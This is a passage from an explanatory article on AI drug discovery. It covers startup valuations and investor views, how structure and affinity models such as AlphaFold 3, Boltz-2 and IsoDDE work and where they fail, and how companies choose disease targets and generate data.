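The price of the software still depends on how much it improves drug development. If a model halved preclinical costs and brought approval forward by two years, it would be worth about $22 million to the customer for each drug that reaches Phase 1, using the figures above and ignoring patents. To earn $380 million a year, the supplier would have to help with about 18 such drugs annually and keep the entire benefit, or with 35 and keep half. It could charge about twice as much for a model that also raised Phase 2 success. Investors who value the company as a software supplier don't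 have to bet on any single drug, but their valuation still depends on whether AI-designed drugs do better in patients.

It also assumes that customers share their data. Innovent's AI head said that large drug companies often prefer to run a model on their own machines. The supplier can't use those results to improve its model unless the contract gives it access to them. Shared data may also be hard to combine. Shaywitz warns that two laboratories can run what looks like the same experiment and get materially different results.

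The kind of data matters too. A laboratory can quickly measure whether a designed molecule binds its target, so a model can learn from many rounds of design and testing, but finding out whether a drug helps patients may take years. Koller argues that this is why AI has advanced much faster in making molecules than in choosing their targets. But Shaywitz notes that public databases already list more than a million molecules that bind, compared with only thousands of marketed drugs. A platform may therefore improve fastest at making binding molecules, which its customers already have plenty of.

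### Which investors believe what

Venture firms seldom publish their valuation models, so outsiders must infer much of their thinking from their investments. Technology investors seem most comfortable with the software view. Chai's backers include Index Ventures, Kleiner Perkins, Sequoia and Battery Ventures, according to The Next Web (2026), and all four mostly fund technology companies. Fenwick, the law firm that represented Chai in the round, says the company will spend the money on data, computing power and engineers. Almost any AI laboratory might spend it the same way, and Boltz has similar plans.

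Technology funds also back Isomorphic, but because it is developing its own drugs, they are betting on both the software and the drugs. So a fund's type is only a rough guide to how that fund values a company.

Specialist biotech investors tend to ask how a drug will get through trials. Two of them gave their views in *AI is not yet driving drug development* (Primack and Rychlewski, Axios, September 2026). Robert Nelsen of Arch Venture Partners was optimistic about the long run, and expects AI to disrupt the industry once there is more data on cells and populations, quicker regulation and eventually quantum computing. Bijan Salehizadeh of NaviMed Capital was more doubtful. He said the biggest costs are in Phases 2 and 3, and feared that AI would help mainly with simpler jobs such as statistics and writing documents for the FDA, while opening hundreds of trial sites, negotiating with them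 and enrolling patients would remain slow and expensive.

Dimension is somewhere in between. Two of its founders came from Lux Capital and the third from Obvious Ventures, and Fidler reports that the firm now manages $1.65 billion, including the $800 million fund it raised in July. It has invested heavily in what it calls the "digitization" of drugmaking. One founder, Nan Li, told Bloomberg Tax in *VC Firm Dimension Raises $500 Million to Bet on AI and Medicine* (2024) that recent advances were a generational shift in the life sciences, and that such periods tend to produce the most interesting companies. BioPharma Dive reported that year that Dimension gives each fund ten years, which its partners said let them back bolder ideas while other investors were moving towards drugs already in trials. The example drug takes about ten years to get from Phase 1 to approval, so even a patient fund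 will probably have to sell many of its stakes before their value is clear. Anthropic has already bought one of Dimension's companies.

Alumni Ventures, another venture firm, gives reasons specific to cancer. In *The Oncology Advantage*, Giani (2026) writes that researchers now understand more of what drives the disease, have more patient data and can better measure whether a treatment is working. The firm therefore believes AI can speed up the whole process. These are good reasons to expect improvement, but few cancer drugs are approved now. At Chancellor's 4.7% approval rate for cancer, the example drug is worth only $36 million before costs, compared with $147 million at the 19.1% rate for blood disorders. Giani acknowledges that clinical results will determine how much of Isomorphic's promise holds up.

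### The sceptics' case

Primack and Rychlewski argue that AI in drug development has generated more excitement than evidence. Venture investors have put more than $40 billion into AI biopharma companies this decade, according to PitchBook, yet very few of the resulting medicines have moved beyond Phase 2. They draw on a 2026 paper by Bender, Shaywitz and colleagues, which described AI's clinical impact as "disappointingly limited". They say AI has become good at identifying candidates, but those candidates have the same problems in Phase 2 as any others. They blame the data, which is sometimes too thin and more often too messy. Their main late-stage exception is a Phase 3 trial by Moderna and Merck that uses AI to choose targets in each patient's tumour, though they consider this closer to making decisions for individual patients than to developing drugs in general.

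The shortage of late-stage drugs is so far only weak evidence about whether AI-designed drugs fail more or less often than others. A company that raised money in 2021 and developed a drug at the normal pace would not expect an approval until about 2031. The shortage is stronger evidence against the claim that AI greatly shortens development, because if it did, some of the early drugs should by now be well ahead of the usual schedule.

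For venture investors to earn 10% a year for ten years, their $40 billion must grow to about $104 billion. Even if the investors owned every drug outright, that would take 52 approved drugs worth $2 billion each, roughly as many as the FDA approves in a year.

Eluri reported in November that investors preferred companies with drugs in trials to those with little more than an AI label, and the formula supports that preference. At Chancellor's rates, a drug that has passed Phase 2 has about a 50% chance of approval. With five years still to wait, the example drug would then be worth about $630 million before subtracting its remaining costs, ten times its value on entering Phase 1. Six such drugs would justify a $3.8 billion valuation without any assumption about AI.

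## How AI models design drug molecules

Many of the models behind these valuations descend from AlphaFold 3, which Google DeepMind and Isomorphic released in May 2024. Its predecessor, AlphaFold 2, predicted the shapes of proteins. AlphaFold 3 also covers DNA, RNA and small molecules, the kind of compound found in most pills, so chemists can use it to predict how a possible drug might fit its target. *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* (Abramson, Adler et al., 2024) describes how the model works, and later models such as Boltz-2 keep the same main parts.

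### From a sequence to a structure

The input is text, with a protein written as a string of letters, one for each amino acid in its chain, and a small molecule as a line of symbols for its atoms and bonds. The software also searches databases for related proteins in other species and lines up their sequences. Two positions that tend to mutate together often touch in the folded protein, so the alignment helps predict its shape. Predictions are less accurate for proteins with few known relatives.

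The network splits the input into tokens, one for each amino acid in the protein and one for each non-hydrogen atom in the small molecule. A protein of 300 amino acids and a drug with 30 such atoms make 330 tokens. The network stores 384 numbers for each token and 128 for each pair of tokens, which describe how the two relate. The 330 tokens form 108,900 pairs, so the network stores about 14 million numbers for the pairs alone.

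A stack of 48 processing blocks, called the pairformer, then refines these numbers. Much of this refinement relies on the geometry of triangles. If A is close to B and B is close to C, then A and C can't be far apart, so the network updates each pair using the other pairs that share a member with it. The computation grows with the cube of the number of tokens, as *TerraBind* (2026) notes, so a complex twice as large takes about eight times as much computation.

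The next module turns the refined numbers into a position for every atom, and the last module estimates how far off those positions are. This last module gives a score for each atom, an expected error for each pair of tokens, and an overall score for the contact between two molecules. In a standard run, AlphaFold 3 produces 25 structures from different random starting points and keeps the one with the highest confidence.

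Predictions with higher confidence scores are generally more accurate, but the score applies to the molecule's predicted position, not to how strongly it binds. The model will predict a position even for a molecule that doesn't bind the protein at all.

### How diffusion works

AlphaFold 3 places the atoms by diffusion, a technique also common in image generators. Training starts from structures in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of structures that laboratories have worked out by experiment. The software shifts every atom by a random amount, and the network has to recover the original positions. In simplified form, training minimises the average of:

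w(σ) × ‖D(x + σε, σ, z) − x‖²

- x is the true set of atom positions.
- ε is random noise and σ is its size, which ranges from tiny shifts to ones that scramble the whole structure.
- z is the description of the molecules that comes out of the pairformer.
- D is the network's estimate of the true positions, given the noisy ones.
- w(σ) is a weight that balances small and large amounts of noise.

Before measuring the error, the software rotates one structure to fit the other as closely as possible, because a molecule's orientation is arbitrary. The full objective also has other terms, including some for the confidence scores.

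The network learns bond lengths and angles by removing a little noise, and the overall arrangement by removing a lot. The overall arrangement is harder to learn. AlphaFold 3 reached 97% of its best accuracy on the structure within single chains after 20,000 training steps, but needed 60,000 to reach that level on the contacts between proteins.

To predict a new structure, the network starts with atoms in random positions, estimates where they belong, moves them part of the way and repeats. *From Benchmark to Bench* (2026), which tested AI agents on drug design tasks, ran Boltz-2 with 200 such steps.

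A one-atom example shows why the result looks sharp. Suppose an atom sits at either −1 or +1 on a line, equally often. The estimate with the smallest squared error is the average of these two positions, weighted by how likely each is given the atom's noisy position. If noise of size 10 has put the atom at 3, the two positions are almost equally likely and the best estimate is 0.03. Later in the process, with noise of size 0.5 and the atom at 0.3, the best estimate is 0.83. Further steps move the atom to +1. A run with different noise could end at −1, but hardly any run ends at 0, where the atom never sits.

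A wrong prediction, however, looks as precise as a right one. Abramson and colleagues found that the model predicted orderly, compact structure in parts of proteins that are actually floppy. They reduced the problem by adding training examples from an older AlphaFold model, which represents such regions as long, loose loops.

### Where structure prediction fails

Before AlphaFold 3, chemists mostly used docking software, which tries a drug in many positions inside a known pocket in the protein and scores each one. Abramson and colleagues compared the two on PoseBusters, a set of 428 protein–drug structures. A prediction counted as correct if the drug's atoms were on average within 2 ångströms of their true positions, a little more than the length of a carbon–carbon bond. AlphaFold 3 greatly outperformed docking, even though it used only the protein's sequence while the docking programs used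 its experimental structure.

AlphaFold 3 also made some basic chemical errors in the same test. In 4.4% of cases it got the handedness of the molecule wrong, and a molecule's mirror image can behave quite differently in the body. It also predicts a single still shape, while proteins move. The protein cereblon, for example, is open when empty and closes around a drug, but AlphaFold 3 always predicts the closed shape. *Boltz-2* (Passaro, Corso and colleagues, 2025) reports that its model often misses large changes of shape too.

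A bigger worry for drug discovery is that the models may rely partly on memorized training data. In 2025 Škrinjar and colleagues published Runs N' Poses, a benchmark of about 2,700 protein–drug structures that became public after the models' shared training cutoff in September 2021. It groups them by similarity to the training data. In the least similar group, AlphaFold 3 was right 23.3% of the time, according to *Isomorphic Labs unveils IsoDDE, a unified AI drug design engine*, a trade-press summary of Isomorphic's tests. On FoldBench, a more general benchmark, it was right 64.9% of the time.

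*Co-folding with a Soup of Representations* (2026) repeated the hardest part of the test on 90 drug molecules. AlphaFold 3 placed 26 of them correctly (29%), ESMFold2 placed 25 and Protenix 19. The average error was more than 11 ångströms, so many of the failures were far from the correct position. The confidence scores did little to identify the correct structures. AlphaFold 3's most confident structure was right 29% of the time, compared with 26% for its average structure. A chemist working on an unfamiliar target would get mostly wrong answers, with little indication of which ones were wrong.

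This fits Booth's expectation that AI will lead companies to crowd onto targets they already know well. The models have the least data for new targets, where a correct structure would be most valuable.

### Predicting how tightly a drug binds

Once chemists have a hit, they make many variants of it and look for one that binds more tightly. They can express binding affinity as an energy or as the concentration of drug needed to occupy half of the target molecules. At room temperature, a tenfold improvement in affinity corresponds to only 1.4 kilocalories per mole, less than the energy of a typical hydrogen bond, so small errors in the energy lead to large errors in affinity.

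The most accurate computational method is a physics simulation called free-energy perturbation, or FEP. To compare drugs A and B, the computer gradually changes A into B twice, once in the protein's pocket and once in water, and calculates the energy each change takes. If the change takes 3.0 kilocalories per mole in water but only 1.6 in the pocket, the difference of 1.4 means B binds about ten times more tightly. Tracking the motion of thousands of atoms makes the simulation too slow for large libraries of molecules.

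Boltz-2, which researchers at MIT and the drug company Recursion released in June 2025, estimates binding more than 1,000 times faster. It predicts the structure of the complex as AlphaFold 3 does, then passes the structure and the pair numbers for the pocket to an extra module, which outputs the probability that the molecule binds and an estimate of how tightly.

The researchers trained this module on millions of public laboratory measurements, including 1.2 million affinity values for about 600,000 compounds. These data are inconsistent because laboratories measure the same drug under different conditions. Many of those differences shift every result in an experiment by the same factor, so Passaro and colleagues put most weight on the difference between two compounds in the same experiment, where the factor cancels out. Boltz-2 is therefore better suited to ranking similar molecules than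 to predicting the absolute affinity of one.

The usual measure of success is the correlation between predicted and measured affinities, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. The table shows three public benchmarks. The second row of Boltz-2 results comes from *STORM* (2026), which describes a competing model.

| Method | Four-target FEP set | OpenFE set | CASP16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEP+, physics simulation | 0.78 | 0.72 | – |
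| Boltz-2, published | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| Boltz-2, rerun for *STORM* | 0.68 | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| IsoDDE, reported by Isomorphic | 0.85 | 0.73 | 0.75 |

The rerun mostly confirms the published figures, though the score on OpenFE, the largest of the three sets, is somewhat lower. Boltz-2 comes close to FEP, but there is still a real gap in accuracy. On the four-target set, Boltz-2's correlation of 0.66 accounts for 44% of the variation in affinity, compared with 61% for FEP's correlation of 0.78.

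Results on private data were more uneven. Recursion tried Boltz-2 on eight of its own experiments, and the correlation between predicted and measured results passed 0.55 in only three. The accuracy of FEP, which is not an AI method, also varies a lot between kinds of protein. A company can't know beforehand whether the predictions will be accurate for its project.

Independent tests suggest that Boltz-2 is useful for finding hits. In *Benchmarking open-source tools for in silico antiviral drug discovery* (2026), the model ranked a true hit above a non-binder about 75% of the time, compared with 58% to 65% for docking. *ToolMol* (2026) compared both methods with a physics simulation, rather than laboratory results, for 32 known compounds for the cancer target c-MET. Boltz-2 accounted for 42% of the variation in the simulation's results, and docking for 9%.

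What Boltz-2 has learned is less clear. The antiviral review reports that Boltz-2's affinity estimates hardly changed when testers moved the drug to a different position or mutated the part of the protein the drug touches, although such a mutation would often make a real drug bind much less tightly. *STORM* uses no three-dimensional structure, yet it roughly matches Boltz-2 on all three benchmarks in the table. Both models may mainly recognise which kinds of molecule tend to bind which kinds of protein.

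There is some evidence against this. In a blog post that the review discusses, Xi Chen found a compound whose measurements for two proteins had been swapped in a public database that Boltz-2 trained on. The model's predictions followed the correct values, which Chen takes as a sign that it has learned some physics. But one compound can't settle the question, and correct data on similar compounds could have led to the same predictions.

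Companies need to know how well Boltz-2 works on unfamiliar chemistry. It did very badly on molecular glues, small drugs that make two proteins stick together, with zero or negative correlation for four of six targets. *On fine-tuning Boltz-2 for protein-protein affinity prediction* (King, Cornwall and colleagues, 2025) adapted the model to predict how tightly two proteins bind, but it did worse than models that read only the proteins' sequences. *From Benchmark to Bench* compared Boltz-2 with a model based on known drug molecules. The two agreed on only one of four targets, and the compounds for that target closely resembled molecules in the Protein Data Bank.

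### Generating new molecules

A company can use an affinity model to screen a catalogue of existing molecules. On a benchmark of past laboratory screens, the top 0.5% of Boltz-2's ranking contained 18.4 times as many active molecules as a random sample of the same size would. Suppose a library has 100,000 molecules, of which 500 are active. Testing 500 at random would find two or three, while testing Boltz-2's top 500 would find about 46 at the benchmark's rate.

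Generative design proposes molecules instead of screening a fixed list. Passaro and colleagues paired Boltz-2 with SynFlowNet, a generator that assembles molecules from available building blocks using known reactions. Boltz-2 scores each proposal, and the generator learns to propose molecules in proportion to their scores, so a molecule with twice the score should come up twice as often. This produces a varied set instead of many copies of the highest-scoring molecule.

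In a test on TYK2, a drug target in immune disease, an AI molecule generator searched a space of 76 billion molecules using about 117,000 Boltz-2 evaluations. Screening a catalogue of 460,160 compounds took about four times as many. A physics simulation predicted that all ten of the generator's final molecules would bind to TYK2, compared with eight of the ten best from the catalogue and none of ten chosen at random.

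However, nobody had made the ten molecules. The simulation started from structures that a Boltz model had predicted, and Passaro and colleagues acknowledge that Boltz-2 does unusually well on the target TYK2. Generators also tend to find molecules that the scoring model overrates, because they search for high scores.

Antibodies, the proteins the immune system uses to bind foreign molecules, give a clearer test because a laboratory can produce and check many designs in a few days. The model keeps the target fixed and generates an antibody to fit a chosen part of its surface. Chai Discovery tested its Chai-2 model this way in 2025 and described the results in the technical report *Zero-shot antibody design in a 24-well plate*. The model generated up to 20 designs for each of 52 targets, none of which had an antibody structure in the Protein Data Bank. About 16% of the designs bound their target,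 and half of the targets had at least one successful design. Chai said the 16% hit rate was more than 100 times that of earlier computational methods.

If every design had the average 16% chance of binding, 20 designs would produce at least one hit for 97% of targets. Chai-2 found hits for only 50%, so its hits must have been concentrated on easier targets, where around a third of designs bound. A customer with a single target therefore has about an even chance of a very good result. Ordering another 20 designs for a target that has already failed will probably help less than the 16% average suggests.

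Even so, this greatly changes the economics of finding a first hit. Laboratories usually find antibodies by immunising animals or screening libraries of millions or billions of variants. Testing 20 designs is cheap enough for a small startup, and Chai went from design to laboratory result in less than two weeks. But the test only measured binding, and an antibody can bind its target tightly without blocking what the target does.

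### IsoDDE and what outsiders can check

The Isomorphic Labs Drug Design Engine (IsoDDE) has the best published scores on most of these tasks. The company described it in a 27-page technical report, *Accurate Predictions of Novel Biomolecular Interactions with IsoDDE* (February 2026). On the least familiar group in Runs N' Poses, IsoDDE was right 50% of the time, more than double AlphaFold 3's 23.3%. On FoldBench the gap was smaller, 76% to 65%, so IsoDDE seems to have improved most where AlphaFold 3 was weakest.

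In a test on 334 new pairs of antibodies and their targets, IsoDDE predicted 39% of the structures with high accuracy, compared with 17% for AlphaFold 3 and 2% for Boltz-2. Its share rose to 59% when it used 1,000 random starts for each pair, which takes far more computing.

Isomorphic Labs (2026) says its IsoDDE system can beat physics simulation at predicting affinity without needing an experimental structure, but the evidence for this is thinner. On the OpenFE set, IsoDDE scored 0.73 and the physics simulation FEP+ scored 0.72, which is a tie. IsoDDE's larger lead, 0.85 to 0.78, comes from a set of just four targets, all of them kinases, a family of enzymes that drug companies have studied for decades. *STORM* gives an uncertainty of 0.06 for Boltz-2's score on that set, nearly as large as the gap between IsoDDE and FEP+. Matching FEP+ in a fraction of the time would still be valuable.

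IsoDDE can also look for pockets where a drug might bind, using only a protein's sequence. Isomorphic tried it on cereblon, a protein whose main pocket chemists had used for 15 years before a 2026 study found a second, hidden one. IsoDDE located both. But hidden pockets are generally still difficult to find. On a scale where 1 is perfect, IsoDDE scored 0.75 for pockets overall and 0.17 for hidden ones. P2Rank, a widely used free tool, scored 0.10 for hidden pockets.

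Outsiders can check part of this because the benchmarks, Boltz-2 and AlphaFold 3 are all public. Anyone with enough computing power can test whether Isomorphic treated its rivals fairly, and it seems to have done so. *Co-folding with a Soup of Representations* reports a rerun in which AlphaFold 3 scored slightly higher, at 29%, on a somewhat different selection of molecules, still far below 50%.

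Third parties can't run IsoDDE, so they have no way to verify its results, as amorehead points out in *Introducing IsoDDE, ready or not*. Isomorphic also hasn't disclosed how the system works or what data it was trained on. The training data matter more for judging the scores, because a test on unfamiliar molecules is only meaningful if the model hasn't seen similar ones, and drug companies hold many structures that were never made public. Diego del Alamo of Takeda noted that Isomorphic had long tried to get access to such data before the report came out, according to Scientific American's *‘An AlphaFold 4’—scientists marvel at DeepMind drug spin-off’s exclusive new AI*.

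Gabriele Corso, who co-developed Boltz-2, doubts that private data were essential, because his own team was still making large gains with public data. Mohammed AlQuraishi of Columbia University, who builds open versions of AlphaFold, called IsoDDE a major advance but added that "we know nothing of the details". Both compete with Isomorphic and have no obvious reason to flatter it, so their willingness to believe the results is some evidence that the results are real.

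*Folding, Reasoning, and Scaling with Open-source Drug Discovery Engine* (2026) introduced OpenDDE, an open model, in July and reported that it had reached IsoDDE's accuracy on several structure benchmarks. The paper made no such claim for affinity. In the September rerun of the hardest Runs N' Poses cases, OpenDDE was right only 16% of the time, the lowest of the four models tested. Different settings may explain some of the low score. If the result holds, open models can match IsoDDE on ordinary complexes but remain well behind on unfamiliar ones.

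The most convincing check would be molecules, but Isomorphic Labs gave no figures for the positive preclinical results it reported in November.

### Why a tight binder is not yet a drug

A drug has to reach its target before it can bind to it. A drug taken as a pill must dissolve in the gut, pass through the gut wall and survive the liver, which breaks down many foreign molecules before they reach the rest of the body. It must then stay in the blood long enough for a practical dose to work. Drugs for brain diseases must also cross the barrier that protects the brain.

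A drug molecule must also avoid binding to other proteins. The allergy drug terfenadine worked well, but it also blocked a channel in heart cells that helps keep the heartbeat regular. This rarely mattered, because the liver quickly converted terfenadine into fexofenadine, which provided most of the benefit. When patients took medicines that slowed this conversion, terfenadine built up and some patients died. Manufacturers withdrew it in the late 1990s, and patients now take fexofenadine instead. Predicting how tightly terfenadine bound to its intended target would not have revealed the danger.

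These requirements often conflict. Adding greasy groups to a molecule tends to make it bind more tightly, but also makes it less soluble and more likely to harm the liver or bind to the wrong proteins. A generator optimized only for affinity will drift toward greasy molecules, so Passaro and colleagues added filters for drug-like properties. Such filters remove obviously bad molecules but can't establish whether a particular one is safe. If a molecule had a 70% chance of being acceptable on each of absorption, toxicity, stability and ease of manufacture, and the four were independent, it would have a 24% chance of passing all four.

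Antibodies have different problems. They can't be taken by mouth because the gut digests them. They must not clump together at the high concentrations needed for an injection or lose their shape after months in a refrigerator. The patient's immune system may also attack them.

After a model designs a molecule, a laboratory has to make it. If the synthesis takes ten steps and each converts 80% of the material, only about 11% is left at the end. Zhang Peng of Deep Potential Technology (DP Technology), who called synthesis a bottleneck, told BioShanghai Week in September 2026 that computational models and automated laboratories should work more closely together, Yicai Global reported. At the same event, Rosie Rodriguez of Relation Therapeutics said that drug companies still often run laboratory and computational work in parallel without using the results of each to guide the other.

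SynFlowNet avoids some of this trouble by proposing only molecules that a supplier expects to be able to make from stock ingredients. As a result, it will seldom suggest the complex molecules and ring-shaped peptides that Zhang finds hardest to make, even though these are sometimes the best way to reach a difficult target.

### How much faster preclinical work has become

Insilico has published more figures on speed than most of its competitors. It reports that about 20 candidates it chose between 2021 and 2024 took 12 to 18 months each from the start of the project, and that it made and tested 60 to 200 molecules in each programme. Conventional programmes often make many hundreds, and sometimes thousands. 林 gives 17 months for Insilico's three discovery steps, which is within the company's range.

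AI projects are usually compared with a traditional average of four and a half years. Yicai Global gives that figure, and under two years with AI, without naming a source for either. The conventional times and costs that 林 quotes match a model of drug development in *How to improve R&D productivity*, which Steven Paul and colleagues at Eli Lilly published in 2010. The baseline is therefore an estimate of industry averages more than 15 years old, rather than a set of recent projects without AI, and laboratories have since become faster for reasons unrelated to AI.

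In the 2010 model, those costs are per approved drug. For a single project, the cash costs of the three steps are $1 million, $2.5 million and $10 million, or $13.5 million in total. Insilico's $2.6 million should therefore be compared with $13.5 million, which makes the saving about 80%. That is still impressive, but less than the 99.6% implied by the original comparison.

Other differences are harder to correct for. Insilico's averages cover only the programmes that produced a candidate. This probably doesn't distort the times much, since the four and a half years are also for a project that gets through every step. But the average costs leave out the money spent on programmes that Insilico gave up. A company working on a protein with known drugs and published structures also starts well ahead of one working on a new protein, whatever software it uses. Finally, Insilico has much of its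 chemistry done in China, where contract laboratories are quick and cheap, and a conventional company could hire the same laboratories.

A fair test would give two teams the same target, budget and laboratory, let only one of them use the models, and count both teams' failures. A company like Innovent would be well placed to run one, because its AI and chemists already generate molecules side by side. Until someone does, it is reasonable to believe that Insilico is much faster than the old average, but not that AI alone saved all three years.

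Laboratory work takes up much of the remaining time. If one round of making and testing molecules takes six weeks, a 17-month programme has time for about 12 rounds of 5 to 17 molecules each. A better model might reduce the number of rounds needed to reach a candidate, but running the model in seconds instead of hours would barely change the schedule.

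## How companies choose disease targets and produce data

A model that designs drugs needs a target, and even a perfectly designed molecule won't treat a disease if the target is wrong. Eli Lilly's heart drug evacetrapib blocked its target, a protein called CETP, as intended, and more than doubled patients' HDL, or "good", cholesterol. But in a trial of about 12,000 people, roughly 13% of those taking the drug had a heart attack, a stroke or another major cardiovascular event, the same share as on placebo. Lilly stopped developing the drug in 2015.

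Companies usually first learn in Phase 2 whether hitting the target changes the disease. Evacetrapib got past Phase 2 because its earlier trials measured cholesterol, which it did change. At Chancellor's rates, 72% of the programmes that enter Phase 2 stop there. Probably a large share of them had the wrong target, but nobody knows exactly how many, because companies also drop drugs over side effects, poor dosing or competition.

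Published research is a weak guide to good targets. *Managing risks in drug discovery* describes a review in which more than two thirds of drug company projects had major discrepancies with the published data. In another review, researchers could reproduce the main findings of only six of 53 landmark cancer studies. These figures are rough because "reproduce" has no agreed definition.

### Evidence from human genetics

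Some people inherit a gene variant that weakens or strengthens a protein, much as a drug would. A disease can change gene activity in a tissue but not the variants a person was born with, so a link between a variant and a disease is good evidence of a cause. People born with a broken copy of the gene PCSK9 have low LDL ("bad") cholesterol and little heart disease, and drugs that block PCSK9 now lower cholesterol in patients. *Shared etiology of Mendelian and complex disease supports drug discovery* gives the further example of IL23R, the gene for an immune receptor. Variants near IL23R affect the risk of Crohn's disease, and ustekinumab, a psoriasis drug that acts on the same immune signal, turned out to treat Crohn's as well.

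Minikel, Painter and colleagues (2024), in *Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success*, measured how much this kind of evidence helps. They took 29,476 pairs of a target and a disease from a commercial database of drug programmes and checked whether genetic studies had linked the target's gene to that disease or a very similar one. Programmes with such support were 2.6 times as likely to get from Phase 1 to the market as those without it. Given Chancellor's average of 6.7%, that ratio implies that about 16% of programmes with genetic support would be approved, compared with 6% of those without. In the valuation example used earlier, a drug worth $2 billion at approval would be worth $125 million on entering Phase 1 with genetic support and $48 million without it, before costs.

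In most disease areas the advantage was largest in Phases 2 and 3 and smallest in Phase 1, which is consistent with genetics helping companies avoid wrong targets. The advantage rose to 3.7 for diseases that a single gene can cause, where researchers can be most confident they have the right gene. The size of the variant's effect made little difference. A drug can block a protein almost completely even if a common variant changes it only slightly.

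Companies have made little use of genetic evidence. Only 4.8% of the target-disease pairs in active trials had genetic support, compared with 4.2% of those no longer in development, a difference that could be due to chance. Much of the genetic evidence is recent, and programmes that started from a genetic finding have taken an average of 13 years to reach a first trial.

The 2.6-fold improvement may not hold for every company that adopts genetics, for two reasons. First, the comparison is retrospective, and most of the genetic evidence appeared after the programmes had begun. It is therefore unclear how much a company would gain by picking targets this way in advance, according to *Mendelian randomization as a tool to inform drug development using human genetics*. Second, most genes linked to a disease have not led to a drug. In type 2 diabetes, Minikel and colleagues found that four of 19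 genes behind inherited forms of the disease were targets of marketed drugs, but only three of the 862 genes from large population studies were targets without that stronger evidence. The population studies give a company hundreds of candidates, often without showing whether to block or boost the protein.

The savings are also smaller than the ratio suggests. *Are drug targets with genetic support twice as likely to be approved?* quotes an older estimate that raising the share of drugs with genetic support from 15% to 50% would cut the direct cost per launched drug by 22%. If genetic support doubles a drug's chance of success, this change raises the average success rate by 30%, so each launch needs 23% fewer attempts.

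### Pictures of altered cells

Recursion, a Utah company, looks for targets by disabling genes in human cells. Robots grow the cells in plates with many small wells. In some wells, they switch off a gene with the gene-editing tool CRISPR, choosing a different gene for each well. In others, they add a drug-like compound instead. The robots then add dyes that stain parts of the cell, such as the nucleus and the mitochondria, and a microscope photographs every well.

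A neural network turns each picture into a long list of numbers. Recursion trains the network by hiding patches of an image and having it fill them in, so nobody has to label millions of photographs. After subtracting the average for untreated cells, the software compares two changes, a and b:

similarity = (a · b) ÷ (|a| × |b|)

The result runs from −1 to 1. If each picture had only two numbers, changes of (2, 1) and (4, 2) would have a similarity of 1, because the second is the same change at twice the strength. Changes of (2, 1) and (−2, −1) are opposites and would score −1. If disabling either of two genes produces similar changes, the genes may belong to the same biological process. If losing a gene causes a disease, a compound that produces the opposite change is a possible treatment.

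The output is a map of relationships covering most human genes, including many that no biologist has studied closely, but it can be misleading. Recursion researchers reported in 2024 that genes close together on a chromosome looked more alike than they should, because CRISPR's cut sometimes removes a long stretch of the chromosome along with the intended gene. Cells in a dish also lack blood flow, an immune system and neighbouring tissues. Many of Recursion's published images show cells from umbilical cord veins, and a gene that matters only in the brain may have no visible effect in those cells.

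### Patients' genes and tissue

Insitro starts with data from people. It trains models to estimate a feature of disease, such as the amount of fat in the liver, from medical scans of volunteers who have also given DNA. A health record may show only whether someone has a diagnosis, while the model gives every volunteer a score, which makes genetic effects easier to detect. The company then searches for variants associated with high or low scores, edits the genes linked to them in cells grown from stem cells, and checks whether the cells change as expected. This produces a short list of targets supported by both human data and cell experiments.

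Relation Therapeutics, a London company that began with osteoporosis, measures gene activity cell by cell in tissue from patients. It combines these measurements with genetic data to predict which genes drive the disease, then alters those genes in the laboratory. The genetic data are important because diseased tissue contains both the causes and the consequences of an illness, and researchers can't tell them apart from a single sample.

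Noetik uses patient tissue mostly to decide who should get a drug. It trains models on thousands of tumour samples to predict which patients will respond, according to SiliconANGLE's *Biotech companies are being reshaped by AI* (2026), and has signed a partnership with the drug company GSK. Its chief executive, Ron Alfa, argues that most drugs fail because companies don't know which patients will benefit. A good drug can fail this way. If a cancer drug helps one patient in four, its average effect in a trial of unselected patients is a quarter of what it would be in a trial of only those it helps, and the trial needs about 16 times as many patients to detect it. But choosing patients well can't make a drug work if its target doesn't matter in any of them, and tumour samples are much easier to get than samples of living brain.

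### Reading the molecules in plants

Enveda starts with the molecule and works on the target later. A plant extract may contain thousands of compounds, most of them unknown to chemists, and purifying each one to work out its structure would take too long. Enveda instead puts the extract through a mass spectrometer, which electrically charges the molecules, measures their mass, then breaks them up and measures the fragments.

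Fragments can distinguish compounds that have the same mass. Theobromine from cocoa and theophylline from tea contain exactly the same atoms, so both appear at a mass of 181. But one small group of atoms sits in a different place, so when the molecules break, theobromine tends to leave a fragment of mass 138 and theophylline one of 124. A chemist can look up these two in a reference library, but most plant compounds aren't in one.

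Enveda trained its model, PRISM, on 1.2 billion such fragment patterns by having it predict peaks that had been hidden. Further training on known compounds lets it estimate the structure and properties of unknown ones. The output is a ranked list of molecules to purify and test. Chemists have to confirm the best candidates because several structures can fit the same pattern, and molecules that are mirror images of each other normally produce identical patterns. Evidence that a compound treats a disease has to come from a plant's history as a medicine or from tests in cells and animals, because mass spectrometry doesn't provide it. Enveda may then have to work out which protein the compound acts on.

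### The laboratory loop

All of these companies could use their models to decide what to measure next. In a closed loop, the model predicts the results of many possible experiments and picks a batch, the laboratory runs it, and the results retrain the model. A common rule gives each experiment a score:

score = predicted effect + κ × uncertainty

Here κ sets how much the company values learning something new. Suppose the model predicts an effect of 0.6 for gene A, with an uncertainty of 0.05, and 0.5 for gene B, with an uncertainty of 0.3. With κ at 1, gene B scores 0.80 and gene A scores 0.65, so B ranks higher despite its smaller predicted effect. If B's measured effect turns out to be lower than predicted, the result still gives the model data on a part of biology where its predictions were uncertain.

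Robots let a laboratory run more experiments in each loop and run them more consistently. Recursion says its robots can run up to 2.2 million experiments a week, counting each well as one. Robots also add the same volume at the same time in every well and record what they did, including in experiments that failed. This reduces the differences between laboratories that Shaywitz warned about. But robots can't make cells grow faster, so if cells need two weeks to respond to a lost gene, the loop can run at most 26 times a year.

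Few drug companies work this way yet, as Rosie Rodriguez pointed out in Shanghai when she spoke of laboratory and computing work running in parallel. At the same event, Tang Fei, head of information technology and AI at the drug company Hutchmed, said the main obstacle to adoption was getting employees and scientists to trust AI-generated results, Yicai Global reported. Tests of one popular kind of model suggest that the scientists' doubts are reasonable.

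### Testing virtual cells

A virtual cell is a model that predicts how a cell will respond to a change, so that a company can skip the experiment. The usual test is to predict how turning one gene up or down affects the activity of all the others. Humans have about 20,000 genes, which form some 200 million possible pairs. That is far too many for any laboratory to test, so an accurate model would be valuable.

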